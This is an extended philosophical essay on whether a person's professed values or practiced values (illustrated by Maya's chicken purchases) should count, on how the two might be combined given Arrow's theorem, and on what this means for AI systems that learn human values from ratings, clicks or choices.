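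Maya lacks the ascetic's willpower, so the first answer is a more serious problem for her. But she has feelings about the birds that agree with her judgment, and she usually falls short because she isn't motivated enough to pay. So it is reasonable to say that she values their welfare incompletely.

Zhang demands more unity than this. In his example, three customers in an ice cream shop each think ice cream sandwiches are good, and each wants one. Peta wants hers to win a bet. Her judgment and desire merely occur together, so Zhang doubts that she values ice cream sandwiches at all. Peter values them "thinly," because he wants one for the same reason he thinks they are good, which is that they are delicious. Petra, who studies the culture of desserts, meets the same condition, but she values them "thickly" because they also partly make her who she is.

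This is a good reason not to decide what Maya values by counting components. Suppose she believes that factory farming is wrong because the birds suffer, and she buys free-range chicken whenever she has guests because it tastes better. She has the right belief and sometimes makes the right purchase, but the belief isn't why she makes it. Buying the chicken because the birds suffer less would be better evidence that she values their welfare, even if she did so only half as often.

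Under Zhang's distinction, we don't have to choose between Maya's two values. She could value both thinly, as Peter at first values ice cream. She could also come to value one thickly without giving up the other. In Zhang's story, Peter gets advice from Petra, starts visiting ice cream shops wherever he travels, makes friends through his interest, and eventually becomes a thick valuer like her. Zhang says thick and thin valuing differ in kind, so Peter has not simply come to want ice cream more. If Maya took up campaigning against cages and organized her friendships and holidays around it, the birds' welfare might become part of who she is, even if she still liked a bargain.

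Unity doesn't guarantee that a value is a person's own, either. Zhang discusses the philosopher Susan Wolf's character Jojo, who admires his father, a dictator, and grows up to be just as cruel. Jojo's judgments, desires and feelings all agree. But Zhang thinks Jojo's values are not his own if his upbringing kept him from ever noticing other values or questioning his father's. A conflicted person like Maya may have thought more about what she values than someone whose attitudes all agree.

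The missing premise therefore seems true in a limited form. A person can partly value something if several of the components are present, the same reasons connect them, and the person does not want to be rid of the attachment. On this account, both Maya's concern for chickens and her thrift are part of what she values.

### Learning to care

Some professed values don't yet meet even this standard, because the person is still acquiring them. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard tries to explain how it can be rational to work at valuing something new. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she asks why someone who doesn't yet appreciate classical music should take a music appreciation class. The student can't simply answer that the music is valuable, because someone who could already see that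 value wouldn't need the class.

Katsafanas explains the puzzle by comparing Jane, the student who promised herself chocolate, with another student, Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would happily take one without coming to appreciate music, but Jane would turn down any shortcut that left her unable to appreciate it. Jane would be pretending to love music more than she does if she said that she listens to symphonies because of its value. But she couldn't truthfully say that she listens only for the grade, as Brad could, because she also wants to be able to appreciate music.

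Callard's solution is that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, a single reason with two parts. One part is something that appeals to her now, such as the grade or a bar of chocolate. The other is the value she hopes to see in music one day. According to Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), people who act on such reasons know that their appreciation is defective and feel the need to improve it.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, a more ordinary kind of self-improvement, and her essay on liberal education illustrates both from her own life. Her example of self-cultivation comes from a visit to relatives in Hungary, who cooked almost nothing without meat. She was a vegetarian, but she decided that refusing their food made her a bad guest, so she gave up vegetarianism and even tried to enjoy the food. She already valued hospitality, and she changed her diet and tastes to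 suit it.

Her decision to become a classicist was different. When she started graduate school, she could not have said what she would get out of it beyond "a fulfilling life." She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was trying to come to like classics, not testing whether she already did. Gradually she began to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts, and responsible for passing the texts on.

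If Maya already cares about chickens, she is engaged in self-cultivation and can say in advance what success would achieve. If she is still learning to care, she is an aspirant. She might visit a farm sanctuary, or agree to cook one meatless dinner a week in return for a glass of good wine, which would be like Jane's chocolate. It would then be wrong to say that she already values the birds' welfare, but misleading to leave it out of an account of her, so we should list it as something she is learning to value.

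Katsafanas doubts that aspirants need a special kind of reason. He compares them to a skilled athlete who wants opponents who might beat him but also wants to win. Together, these aims amount to wanting difficult but beatable opponents, and nobody thinks that calls for a new theory. He also points out that most people only partly understand their goals. Jane can say that music seems valuable, that she would like to understand why, and that people she respects love it. Those are ordinary reasons, and Maya could give similar ones about chickens by pointing to her housemate.

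He seems right that ordinary reasons can explain much of what aspirants do. But the argument for including aspirational values depends only on the fact that people work at acquiring values, which he and Callard both accept even though they disagree about the structure of aspirants' reasons.

### What saying it adds

So far we have treated Maya's words as a report, accurate or not, on her state of mind. Several philosophers think that sincerely declaring a value also commits the speaker to something, and so changes what is true of her.

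In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), Charles Taylor argued that when people put into words what matters to them, the words help to shape it as well as describe it. If Maya has felt vaguely uneasy about meat for years and finally says "It's the cages I can't stand," her unease becomes more definite, and she may start to notice cages and read about them. Taylor also thought that such descriptions can be wrong or self-deceiving, so people cannot give themselves any value they like just by claiming it.

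In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as one psychological fact among others and weighs it against his record, he will probably predict that he will gamble again. But whether he keeps his resolution is up to him, and if he only predicts what he will do, he avoids a decision he has to make.

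Maya can also look at herself in these two ways. Her housemate has to work out what she values from evidence such as her receipts. Maya can do that too, but she can also ask herself whether chickens matter, and answer by thinking about chickens. Moran calls this kind of answer an avowal. If Maya said, "Judging by my receipts, I don't care about animals," she might be right, but she would be talking about herself as if she were someone else.

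Victoria McGeer adds that people make many of their statements about themselves true by living up to them. When Maya tells her friends that she cares about animals, she gives them a reason to expect certain behavior and to complain if they don't see it. If she takes their complaints seriously and changes what she does, what she says about herself becomes more reliable over time. But her friends will rightly stop believing her if she keeps declaring the value and dismisses every lapse.

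The commitment creates an obligation, but not the value itself. Once Maya has professed her concern, she owes her friends an explanation for the chicken in her fridge that she would not have owed them if she had kept quiet. But professing concern does not give her any compassion that she lacked. The choice-blindness experiments are a further reason for caution, since people who explained answers they had never given sometimes still held the new attitudes a week later. If speaking for a view can help to create it, this can happen even when someone else planted the view.

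Maya's professing a value is a limited reason to count it among her values, because it makes her answerable for the value and can help her acquire it. How strong a reason it is depends on what she does afterwards.

### Telling aspiration from lip service

Someone who pays lip service to animal welfare can use the same words as someone who is trying to live by it. Five kinds of evidence help to tell them apart:

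| Evidence | Someone who is trying | Someone paying lip service |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Works at changing what they do or feel | Does only what others will see |
| Cost | Gives something up, including in private | Gives up little or nothing |
| Regret | Is sorry about the harm | Is sorry that someone noticed |
| Correction | Admits a lapse and adjusts | Explains why it didn't count |
| Change | Improves unevenly over months | Stays the same |

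Suppose Maya keeps her receipts for six months. In the first three months, she makes 13 shopping trips and buys the cheap chicken every time. In the next three, she buys free-range on 4 of 13 trips, paying £3 extra each time. She also buys tofu twice, lets it spoil once, and learns to cook one lentil dish that her children will eat.

The spoiled tofu is evidence of effort, although by itself it looks like failure. Comparing Maya with Brad and Jane may help show what the effort is for. If she would be satisfied with getting all the credit for caring about animals without changing anything, she resembles Brad, who wants only the grade. If she would keep looking for lentil recipes after her friends had stopped asking, she resembles Jane.

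The cost so far is £12, which is not much over six months. But she paid it at a supermarket till with no friends watching, so she wasn't simply trying to impress people. Cost also has to be judged against what a person can afford. For someone on a tight budget, £12 may show more concern than a rich person's large donation to an animal charity.

Regret can be evidence of what someone values because it is hard to produce at will. Na'aman (2015), in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself*, holds that our regrets about harm to the things we value reflect how far our attachments make us who we are. If Maya is sorry for the bird, her regret is good evidence that she is attached to its welfare. But people can also feel bad about breaking a rule they don't care about. Rudy-Hiller borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being "in the grip" of one through habit or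 social pressure. Rudy-Hiller's example is someone who has kept strictly kosher since childhood and suddenly realizes that the rules mean nothing to her. She might well have felt guilty about a lapse before then. Maya's guilt could similarly come from years of living with a vegan.

We may learn more from how she responds to correction. If her housemate points to the cheap chicken in her bag, she might adjust the value to fit the purchase by saying that this farm is better than most, or that she only ever meant beef. Someone who aspires to the value knows that she falls short and has less reason to hide it. But some people agree with every criticism to end the conversation, so her housemate should look at what she buys the following week.

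A change from 0 in 13 to 4 in 13 is encouraging, though four purchases could also reflect a special offer or a visit from her mother-in-law. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason notes that the process can move in fits and starts as well as smoothly. One bad month would therefore prove little, and even giving up would not prove that Maya had been insincere. Callard calls her own career as a classicist "brief and doomed," but she was clearly trying to become one.

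Of the five, private cost and sustained effort deserve the most weight because they are hardest to fake, and guilt deserves the least. Given her record, Maya's professed value is probably more than talk. If she had bought the cheap chicken on all 26 trips, never tried anything else, and got annoyed whenever her housemate raised the subject, her professed value would be little more than talk, however bad she said she felt.

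These tests don't show whether Maya is an aspirant or already values the birds' welfare but is weak-willed, since she would make efforts and feel regret in either case. To find out, we could ask her what a better life for a chicken is like and why it matters. If she already values the birds' welfare, she should have a lot to say, while an aspirant may be able to say little more than that it seems important.

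### Does this let hypocrites off?

One objection is that, under this view, people like Maya get undeserved credit for caring about animals while paying someone to mistreat them. A politician who praises public schools but sends his children to private ones could similarly claim to value both.

The politician may be lying, in which case he has no professed value to include. If he is sincere, including his practiced value counts against him as well as for him, because he would surely prefer people to judge him by his speeches. More importantly, saying that someone holds a good value doesn't excuse them for acting against it. Rudy-Hiller imagines a young admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand who preaches selfishness but is habitually kind. One day she notices the mismatch, summons her willpower, and scornfully refuses to volunteer for a local charity. She really cares about kindness, but we still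 blame her for refusing. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can deserve blame for actions that don't express their real selves, as long as the actions show a lack of proper regard for others.

In *Responsibility and the shallow self*, Reis-Dennis (2017) goes further and argues that anger and blame can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the person's deep self, cares or will. Even without that claim, Maya's housemate can accept that she cares about chickens and still blame her for what she buys. He might even blame her more than he would blame someone who had never thought about it, since she knows better.

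The objection therefore fails to show that Maya doesn't value animals. It does show a danger in telling people that they value what they profess, because they may take comfort in it and change nothing. The tests for lip service offer some protection, since Maya can't pass them just by saying the right thing and feeling bad.

Another objection, that the view attributes contradictions to people, fails because valuing two things that conflict is not a contradiction. Tiberius gives the example of Bob, who values both his work and his family but doesn't have enough time for both. Nobody would say that he must value only one. We would contradict ourselves if we said that Maya both values and does not value the welfare of chickens, in the same sense. But her purchases give us no reason to say that, since they show that she usually puts price ahead of the chickens' welfare, which she can do while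 still valuing it. Even if she held inconsistent beliefs about chickens, we could describe them without being inconsistent ourselves.

A more difficult objection is that the view is trivial, because everything a person says or does counts as showing some value. Rudy-Hiller complains about a similar move by defenders of the real self. They can say that the Rand admirer's refusal expressed her dislike of conformity, or that an unwilling addict expresses how much he cares about pleasure. Someone could also say that a man who hands his wallet to a robber expresses how much he values staying alive.

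We can answer this objection by requiring evidence of the value beyond the action it is supposed to explain. If the Rand admirer also refuses to follow fashions and enjoys being the only dissenter in a meeting, we can reasonably think she values nonconformity. If we infer the value only from her refusal to help the charity, it doesn't explain that refusal. We have also already excluded several candidates, including Peta's ice cream sandwich, Callard's opera, the addict's drug, and values that a person merely professes. There is still no exact point at which Maya would have enough of the components. This makes the view vague about some people, but it isn't trivial if it gives clear answers about many others.

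The last objection is that the view describes Maya without telling anyone what to do. But it does rule out some policies for her housemate, who is in the shop with her money and now knows that she values both the birds and the £3. He would give no weight to the birds if he always bought the cheapest chicken, and no weight to the money if he spent her whole food budget on the best-kept birds in the country.

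Tiberius thinks that Bob may get more fulfillment overall by doing reasonably well at both work and family than by excelling at one, partly because each extra hour at work achieves less and partly because his health and enjoyment would suffer. Similarly, Maya might be better served by having the better chicken some weeks than by the same choice every week. But Tiberius also says that values can fit together in several ways, so a person has a set of roughly equally good possible lives rather than a single best one. The objection therefore still stands, because the housemate can't tell from this whether to buy the better chicken today or next week. To answer it, the housemate needs a rule for weighing one value against the other.

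## How could the two be combined into one ranking?

If Maya's professed and practiced values both count, her housemate needs a rule that turns them into one dinner. Suppose he can buy factory-farmed chicken (A), free-range chicken (B), or no meat at all (C). He asks Maya to rate each option from 0 to 10 by how good a choice she thinks it is, and works out a second set of ratings from what she buys at different prices. The numbers are invented:

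| Option | Professed score | Practiced score |
|---|---|---|
| A: factory-farmed chicken | 0 | 10 |
| B: free-range chicken | 7 | 6 |
| C: no meat | 10 | 0 |

The options rank C, B, A by her professed values and A, B, C by her practiced values. Some reasonable rules for combining the two rankings don't choose B, which looks like the natural compromise, and others choose it for odd reasons.

### Going only by agreement

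The most cautious rule ranks one option above another only when nothing contradicts that ranking. For people whose choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, designed a rule that ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If Maya orders free-range chicken a week ahead but buys factory-farmed chicken at the till, the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as an "ancillary condition," something that may change what someone picks but shouldn't affect how an adviser evaluates the options.

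The rule never produces a circle like the one among Thoma's flats. It also never overrules a choice, because no option in a set ranks above one that the person has picked from that set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this second property ranks fewer pairs.

But their rule leaves out what people say. If Maya never goes without meat when chicken is on sale, the rule ranks C below both chickens, however highly she speaks of lentils. We can extend the idea to her professed values by ranking one option above another only if it scores higher on both lists. Bernheim and Rangel don't propose this, since they want to judge by choices alone. It is closer to the work of Green and Hojman, whom they discuss. Green and Hojman explain odd choices as compromises between conflicting rankings that a person holds at once, and they count one outcome as better only if all those rankings agree.

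The extended rule doesn't rank any of Maya's three options above another, because her two lists put them in opposite orders. But suppose there is also a branded factory-farmed chicken (D), which comes from slightly roomier sheds and costs more than the free-range one. D gets a professed score of 1 and a practiced score of 2. B beats D on both lists, so the housemate can rule D out.

Agreement between the two lists can also show him what to look for. If a special offer made free-range chicken as cheap as factory-farmed, and Maya then preferred it in the shop too, B would beat A on both lists. On an ordinary day, though, he still has to choose one of A, B and C, even if Thoma is right that a ranking can properly stay incomplete.

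### Weighting the scores

He could instead add the scores together, giving the professed scores a weight of w and the practiced scores a weight of 1 − w. The totals are then:

- A: 0 × w + 10 × (1 − w) = 10 − 10w
- B: 7 × w + 6 × (1 − w) = 6 + w
- C: 10 × w + 0 × (1 − w) = 10w

B beats A when 6 + w > 10 − 10w, or w is above 4/11 (about 0.36). B beats C when 6 + w > 10w, or w is below 2/3 (about 0.67). The housemate doesn't need an exact weight, because B wins anywhere between those limits. At equal weights, B scores 6.5 and the others score 5.

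If he had recorded the practiced scores on a scale from 0 to 20, A would get 20, B would get 12 and C would still get 0. The ranking and the relative gaps would be the same as before. But at equal weights, A would now score 10, B 9.5 and C 5, so A would win. Maya's dinner would change because her housemate had used a different scale.

Equal weights on the new scale have the same effect as weights of one third and two thirds on the old one. So until we know how one point of professed value compares with one point of practiced value, "equal weights" has no meaning, and it is useless to argue about whether w should be 0.4 or 0.6.

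Economists have a similar problem when they combine the preferences of different people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers things isn't enough to solve the problem, because we also have to compare those strengths between people. In Maya's case, knowing that B beats A by 7 professed points and loses by 4 practiced points doesn't tell us which gap is bigger.

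Stretching each list so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 10, as in the original table, is an obvious remedy, but it makes the result depend on which options are listed. Suppose the shop also sells foie gras, which Maya never buys and considers as far below factory-farmed chicken as factory-farmed chicken is below no meat. Its professed score would be −10. Stretching the professed list to run from 0 to 10 then gives foie gras 0, A 5, B 8.5 and C 10. If foie gras has a practiced score of 0, the practiced list stays the same. At equal weights, A now scores 7.5 and B scores 7.25, so Maya's low rating of foie gras leads the housemate to buy factory-farmed chicken.

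Money doesn't seem to offer a common scale for professed and practiced values. Suppose Maya says she would pay £4 extra for free-range chicken but in fact pays no more than £1 extra. The housemate could average the two figures and buy it whenever it costs less than £2.50 extra. But the £4 is mainly a prediction of what she would do, and apparently a bad one, not a measure of how much she thinks the bird's life matters. Her principle that nobody should buy factory-farmed meat doesn't specify an amount to pay.

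### Treating the rankings as votes

Voting seems to avoid the problem because it uses only the order of the options. In a 1986 essay, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem about voting to a single person who ranks the same options in several ways. They named the essay after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast.

Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could meet five conditions. Applied to Maya's two rankings, they are:

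| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Any rankings | The rule works whatever the two rankings are |
| Proper ordering | The result ranks every pair of options, perhaps with ties, and is never inconsistent or circular |
| Unanimity | If both rankings put x above y, so does the result |
| Independence | The result for x and y depends only on how the two rankings order x and y |
| No dictator | Neither ranking prevails in every disagreement |

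Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five if there are three or more options. With two rankings, any rule that meets the first four must let the same ranking win every disagreement.

Maya's case shows why. Suppose the housemate calls every disagreement a tie. A then ties with both B and D, so B and D should tie with each other. But B beats D in both rankings, so the result is not a proper ordering. He must let one ranking win at least one disagreement.

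Suppose he follows Maya's professed ranking where it puts C above A and her practiced ranking puts A above C. Now imagine that her professed order were C, A, B and her practiced order were A, B, C. The combined ranking must still put C above A, because her two rankings order that pair as before. It must also put A above B, because both rankings do. It must therefore put C above B, so it follows the professed ranking on a second pair where the two disagree. Similar steps show that it must follow the professed ranking on every pair.

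Arrow assumed that each ranking compares all the options, which is a strong assumption about someone's values. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) allows gaps and finds that this doesn't help. Under conditions much like Arrow's, the ranking from one part of a person's identity settles every disagreement, and the person has no view wherever that ranking has a gap. Binder avoids this by excluding some combinations of rankings. Her rule then puts x above y if at least one ranking does and none puts y above x. This is more useful than requiring every ranking to agree. Maya has no principles about washing-up liquid, for example, so her habits alone can settle which brand her housemate should buy for her.

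### What each way out gives up

Anyone who wants to combine the rankings anyway has to drop one of Arrow's conditions or use more information than rankings contain. In *Faustian Agents*, the economics blogger Vienneau (2010) explains that Krause later called a person's method of choosing among such rankings their "character." On this approach, two people with the same inner conflict can settle it differently without either making a mistake.

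Maya's housemate could drop the no-dictator condition. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes a philosopher of science who does this for the choice between scientific theories, by letting fruitfulness override criteria such as simplicity. For Maya, it would mean always buying A or always giving up meat. That might be right if only one of her rankings counted, but it is a strange way to recognize both.

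He could give up a proper ordering and call every disagreement a tie. Allan Gibbard showed that if we keep Arrow's other conditions but allow ties to be inconsistent with one another, some group of voters always gets its way when its members agree, and each member can block any result they oppose. If both of Maya's rankings belong to this group, we are back to relying only on what the two rankings agree on.

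If we give up independence, we can use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option it beats in each ranking. With only A, B and C, each option gets 2 points. With D added, B gets 4 points, A and C get 3 each, and D gets 2. B wins only because of where D comes in the rankings. If both rankings put D last, A, B and C would tie at 4 points each, even though Maya would still rank those three in the same order each time. It seems wrong for her choice between two chickens to depend on her opinion of a third that nobody is going to buy.

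Maya's housemate could also stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. Her options lie along a line from A through B to C, and each of her rankings has its favorite at one end and falls steadily from there. When all the rankings fall steadily away from a favorite and there is an odd number of them, majority voting always gives a proper ordering. Maya has only two, so he would need to add a third, "phantom" ranking to break ties. If its favorite is B, then B wins, and if its favorite is A, then A wins, so he would in effect choose her dinner by choosing the phantom. The method also fails once D is an option, because D fits nowhere on the line.

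The philosopher Susan Hurley has a better reason for dropping this condition. Unlike a voter, a moral criterion always ranks the same options the same way. If the criterion is how little the birds suffer, Maya's options can have only one order, so the rule need not handle an imaginary Maya whose professed order is C, A, B. This blocks the proof above, which relied on that order.

However, other versions of the theorem use only the rankings a person has. They require the rule to treat two pairs alike whenever the rankings agree or disagree about both in the same way. Maya's two rankings disagree about A and B in the same way as about B and C, so the same ranking must win both times, or both must be ties. Ties are impossible once D is included, so one ranking again wins every disagreement. The housemate could avoid this result only by saying that more is at stake between A and B than between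 B and C, which is information that rankings don't contain.

Unanimity is the least tempting condition to drop. Without it, he could buy D when both of Maya's rankings favor B.

Grades add information without breaking any of the five conditions. Suppose that by Maya's professed values A is terrible, B is good and C is excellent, while by her practiced values A is excellent, B is acceptable and C is terrible. If we give each option the lower of its two grades, B is acceptable and the others are terrible, so B wins. With this method, the comparison between A and B also doesn't depend on foie gras or D.

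But "acceptable" must mean the same thing on both lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people can have very different standards for awarding grades, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich have proposed a common language of grades for comparing scientific theories, but the philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks scientists usually can't compare support from different criteria in this way. Maya can explain her standard for "good," but her housemate has to decide for himself what counts as "acceptable" in a pile of receipts, so he still needs a common scale.

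People's minds may not follow any perfect rule for combining their values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) models a person's preferences as a combination of many social influences, and treats Arrow's theorem as a limit on how such influences can combine. The paper suggests that this limit helps the model fit known features of human thought, such as people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in another way. If this is right, we should expect some of Maya's inconsistency in anyone with several values.

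### Letting Maya's own views set the weights

If the housemate can't calculate the right weights, he could ask Maya what they should be. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't reveal values, published a research agenda in 2019 for combining one person's preferences into a single scale that an AI could act on. The agenda relies heavily on what he calls meta-preferences, which are a person's preferences about their own preferences.

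Armstrong's plan starts with the comparisons people make in their heads, as when Maya pictures a crowded shed and wishes the chickens were outside. She makes some of these comparisons unprompted, and others could come from short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change her views. The next step is to put the preferences on a common scale and add them up with weights. Meta-preferences then adjust the result. For example, Maya's wish to care more about animals gives her concern for chickens extra weight. Armstrong also wants some assurance that errors and arbitrary decisions along the way won't lead to a terrible outcome.

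That last aim looks achievable in Maya's case. B ranks first for weights between 0.36 and 0.67 on the original scale, and between about 0.53 and 0.8 when the practiced scores are doubled. A weight of 0.6 therefore puts B first on both scales, so the housemate doesn't need to know which scale is right if he knows that one of them is.

Maya's meta-preferences only partly help him choose w. Her wish to care more about animals is a reason to raise it, but doesn't settle by how much. The amount matters, because moving from 0.6 to 0.7 on the original scale takes her from free-range chicken to no meat. Her meta-preferences may also conflict, since she might want both to be more compassionate and to nag people less about food.

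What she says about the weights can differ from what she does about them, too. Suppose she says that her professed values should get a weight of 0.8, but she so rarely tries to change her habits that 0.2 would be a fairer reflection of her behavior. The housemate needs a weight to combine these two opinions about weights. If he uses the same w for this, then w must equal 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w), which makes it 0.5, and B wins on the original scale. If her behavior suggested 0.1 instead, w would be one third and A would win. If she said 1 and her behavior suggested 0, the equation would be w = w, and every weight would satisfy it. (This calculation is only an illustration, and not part of Armstrong's plan.)

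He could avoid it by counting only what she says about the weights. But that favors her professed values before the weighing starts, just as letting Alexander's conscious mind judge its own dispute with the unconscious would favor the conscious mind.

Readers of Armstrong's work have raised other difficulties. One thought that several imperfect methods that fail in different ways would do better together than any single theory of what a person values. Armstrong agreed that using several methods helps, but replied that we can't say what counts as a failure without a theory. That seems right in principle, though the housemate can recognize some failures, such as buying D, without one. Another reader pointed out that the trade-offs multiply quickly. If a person wants to keep ten things within limits, and each can be too low, too high or about right, there are 59,049 possible combinations.

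People's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. Maya wants chickens to live "naturally," but someone has to decide what that means for a breed that farmers created and could not survive in the wild. An error in that decision would carry through to the final scale, however carefully anyone chose the weights.

### Dividing the work

Perhaps Maya's two sets of values can apply to different decisions. She could use her aspirations to make long-term plans, such as what to learn to cook and which farms to support, and her practiced values to decide what to eat from day to day. Many people seem to live roughly like this, and it doesn't require measuring both sets of values on a common scale.

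But a long-term plan about food consists mostly of daily dinners. If Maya's habits decide every dinner, she will eat factory-farmed chicken all year, whatever she has planned. Her plans can affect what she eats only if they limit her daily choices.

One way to do that is to take turns, with factory-farmed chicken one week and no meat the next. If we can average scores over time, this gives her 5 on each list. But free-range chicken every week gives her 7 on the professed list and 6 on the practiced one, so even the rule that goes only by agreement ranks it above taking turns. If free-range chicken had scored only 4 on each list, taking turns would have been better. Whether to compromise at every meal or alternate between extremes depends on how good the middle option is, and we can find that out without comparing the two lists.

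Dividing the *comparisons* between the two sets of values can also fail. Suppose Maya's professed values decide between the two factory-farmed chickens, A and D, and her practiced values decide between factory-farmed and free-range. Her professed values put D above A, her practiced values put A above the free-range B, and both put B above D, so the ranking is circular. Sen found the same problem in politics, where giving each person the final say over some private matter can conflict with respecting preferences that everyone shares.

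It works better to use Maya's professed values to rule out options and her practiced values to rank the rest. Her principle suits this method because it forbids something instead of giving it a score. It rules out A and D, and her practiced values favor B of the remaining options. Options should be ruled out by a fixed standard, though. If the housemate removed only the option that her professed values ranked last, factory-farmed chicken would be allowed again once the shop started selling foie gras, because foie gras would then rank last.

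This arrangement gives priority to what Maya decides in advance, and she might object to that at the till. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people trust the advance choice because it is free of immediate temptation, while others trust the choice made on the spot because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They say that the pattern of choices can't settle this dispute. Mitrouchev and Buonomo suggest that which of a person's "selves" has authority could partly depend on what makes someone the same person over time. But even if Maya is clearly the same person when she plans and when she shops, she still has to decide which of her two judgments to follow.

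Passing appetites can affect advance choices too. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. A plan that Maya makes when she is hungry may therefore reflect her appetite more than her aspirations.

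Her housemate could ask her to set the menu twice, once after Sunday lunch and once on a weekday evening before she has eaten. If she leaves factory-farmed chicken off both times, he has a good reason not to buy it for her, even on a day when she would have bought it herself.

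## Which "human values" are AI systems meant to follow?

Maya might hand the shopping to an AI agent instead of her housemate. Someone then has to decide what the agent learns from, and that choice will favor either what she does or what she says. The agent will mostly buy factory-farmed chicken if it learns from her receipts, but may never buy it if it learns from her messages to friends.

Developers face this choice with every system that learns from people. Recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos a person sees, learn mostly from behavior such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text, which contains both what people profess and descriptions of what they do. Developers then usually adjust the model using ratings. The model produces two answers to the same request, a rater picks the better one, and training makes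 answers of that kind more likely.

A rating is hard to classify as words or deeds. The rater makes a choice, but she gives nothing up and doesn't have to live with the answer, so a rating is more like a stated preference than a revealed one. For example, a rater might pick a reply that recommends lentils but not eat them herself.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, listed six things that an AI system could follow. He wrote before most people had used a chatbot, but developers still choose among much the same options. Applied to Maya's shopping agent, they are:

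| Target | What the agent would go by |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact words of her shopping list |
| Intentions | What she meant by the list |
| Revealed preferences | Her receipts |
| Ideal preferences | What she would want if she were informed and rational |
| Interests | What is good for her |
| Values | What is morally right, as she or her society sees it |

Only the last could lead the agent to spare the chickens even if Maya didn't care about them at all. Gabriel thought people disagree too much about morality for developers to pick one moral theory and build it in. He proposed looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. This makes endorsement the standard, but people would be endorsing a rule for the machine. Maya could endorse the rule "buy what the customer asks for, and be honest about where it came from" without deciding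 what she thinks about chicken.

### What people click on and what they say they want

The clearest test of the difference on real people comes from social media. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected about ten posts that Twitter's ranking had picked, largely by predicting what the user would click, like or share. They also collected about ten of the newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about both sets, including whether they wanted to see posts like these.

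Among the political posts that Twitter's ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the newest political posts. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the newest ones. Across all topics, though, they liked the ranked posts slightly better. So clicks predicted what people wanted to see adequately in general but poorly on politics, perhaps because people click on things that make them angry.

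Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the posts that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility. But it also contained less content from the other political side, so it might reinforce echo chambers.

Nobody used this third feed. We know what it would have contained, but not whether people would have kept reading it or been glad of it a month later. People answering a survey may also exaggerate how much they like civil posts, as they exaggerate what they would pay for a clean coast.

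The echo chambers raise a further problem, because "what users say they want" can mean either their professed values or their stated preferences about particular posts, and the two can conflict. Someone might sincerely believe that citizens should listen to their opponents, yet answer no whenever a survey asks whether she wants to see one of their posts. To follow her professed value, a feed would have to show her some posts that she neither clicks on nor asks for.

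### Preferences in place of values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, but researchers in the field often don't specify which they mean. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. In 82% of the papers, researchers used preferences as a stand-in for values, and in only 9% did they use principles. In 91%, they did not specify whose values they meant.

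The 82% probably overstates how far the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, all closely connected with training models on human feedback, and looked for others that cited them. Papers that cite those four are more likely to use such feedback too. Some of the questions were also hard to answer consistently. Pairs of readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values.

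Smart and colleagues connect the use of ratings with the economic theory of *revealed* preference. Yet one of their four starting papers, in which OpenAI researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, describes the ratings as *stated* preferences, mostly those of the raters and the researchers. The field has apparently not settled whether ratings, its main source of information about human values, count as what people say or what they do.

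*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) is the most thorough critique of this approach, which they call "preferentist." Among other things, they criticize the formula that many programs use to infer preferences from choices. The formula gives each option a utility, U, and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to e^(βU), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and she makes fewer mistakes as β grows.

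Suppose a program applies this to Maya's last 26 shopping trips, on which she bought 22 cheap chickens and 4 free-range ones. The ratio is 5.5, so β times the difference in utility must be about 1.7. The difference could be 1.7 with β = 1, or 0.85 with β = 2, and we can't tell which from her purchases. Either way, the result implies that Maya prefers the cheap chicken and bought the four free-range ones by mistake. But she bought all four in the last three months, when she was trying to change, so the formula treats the best evidence of her effort as noise.

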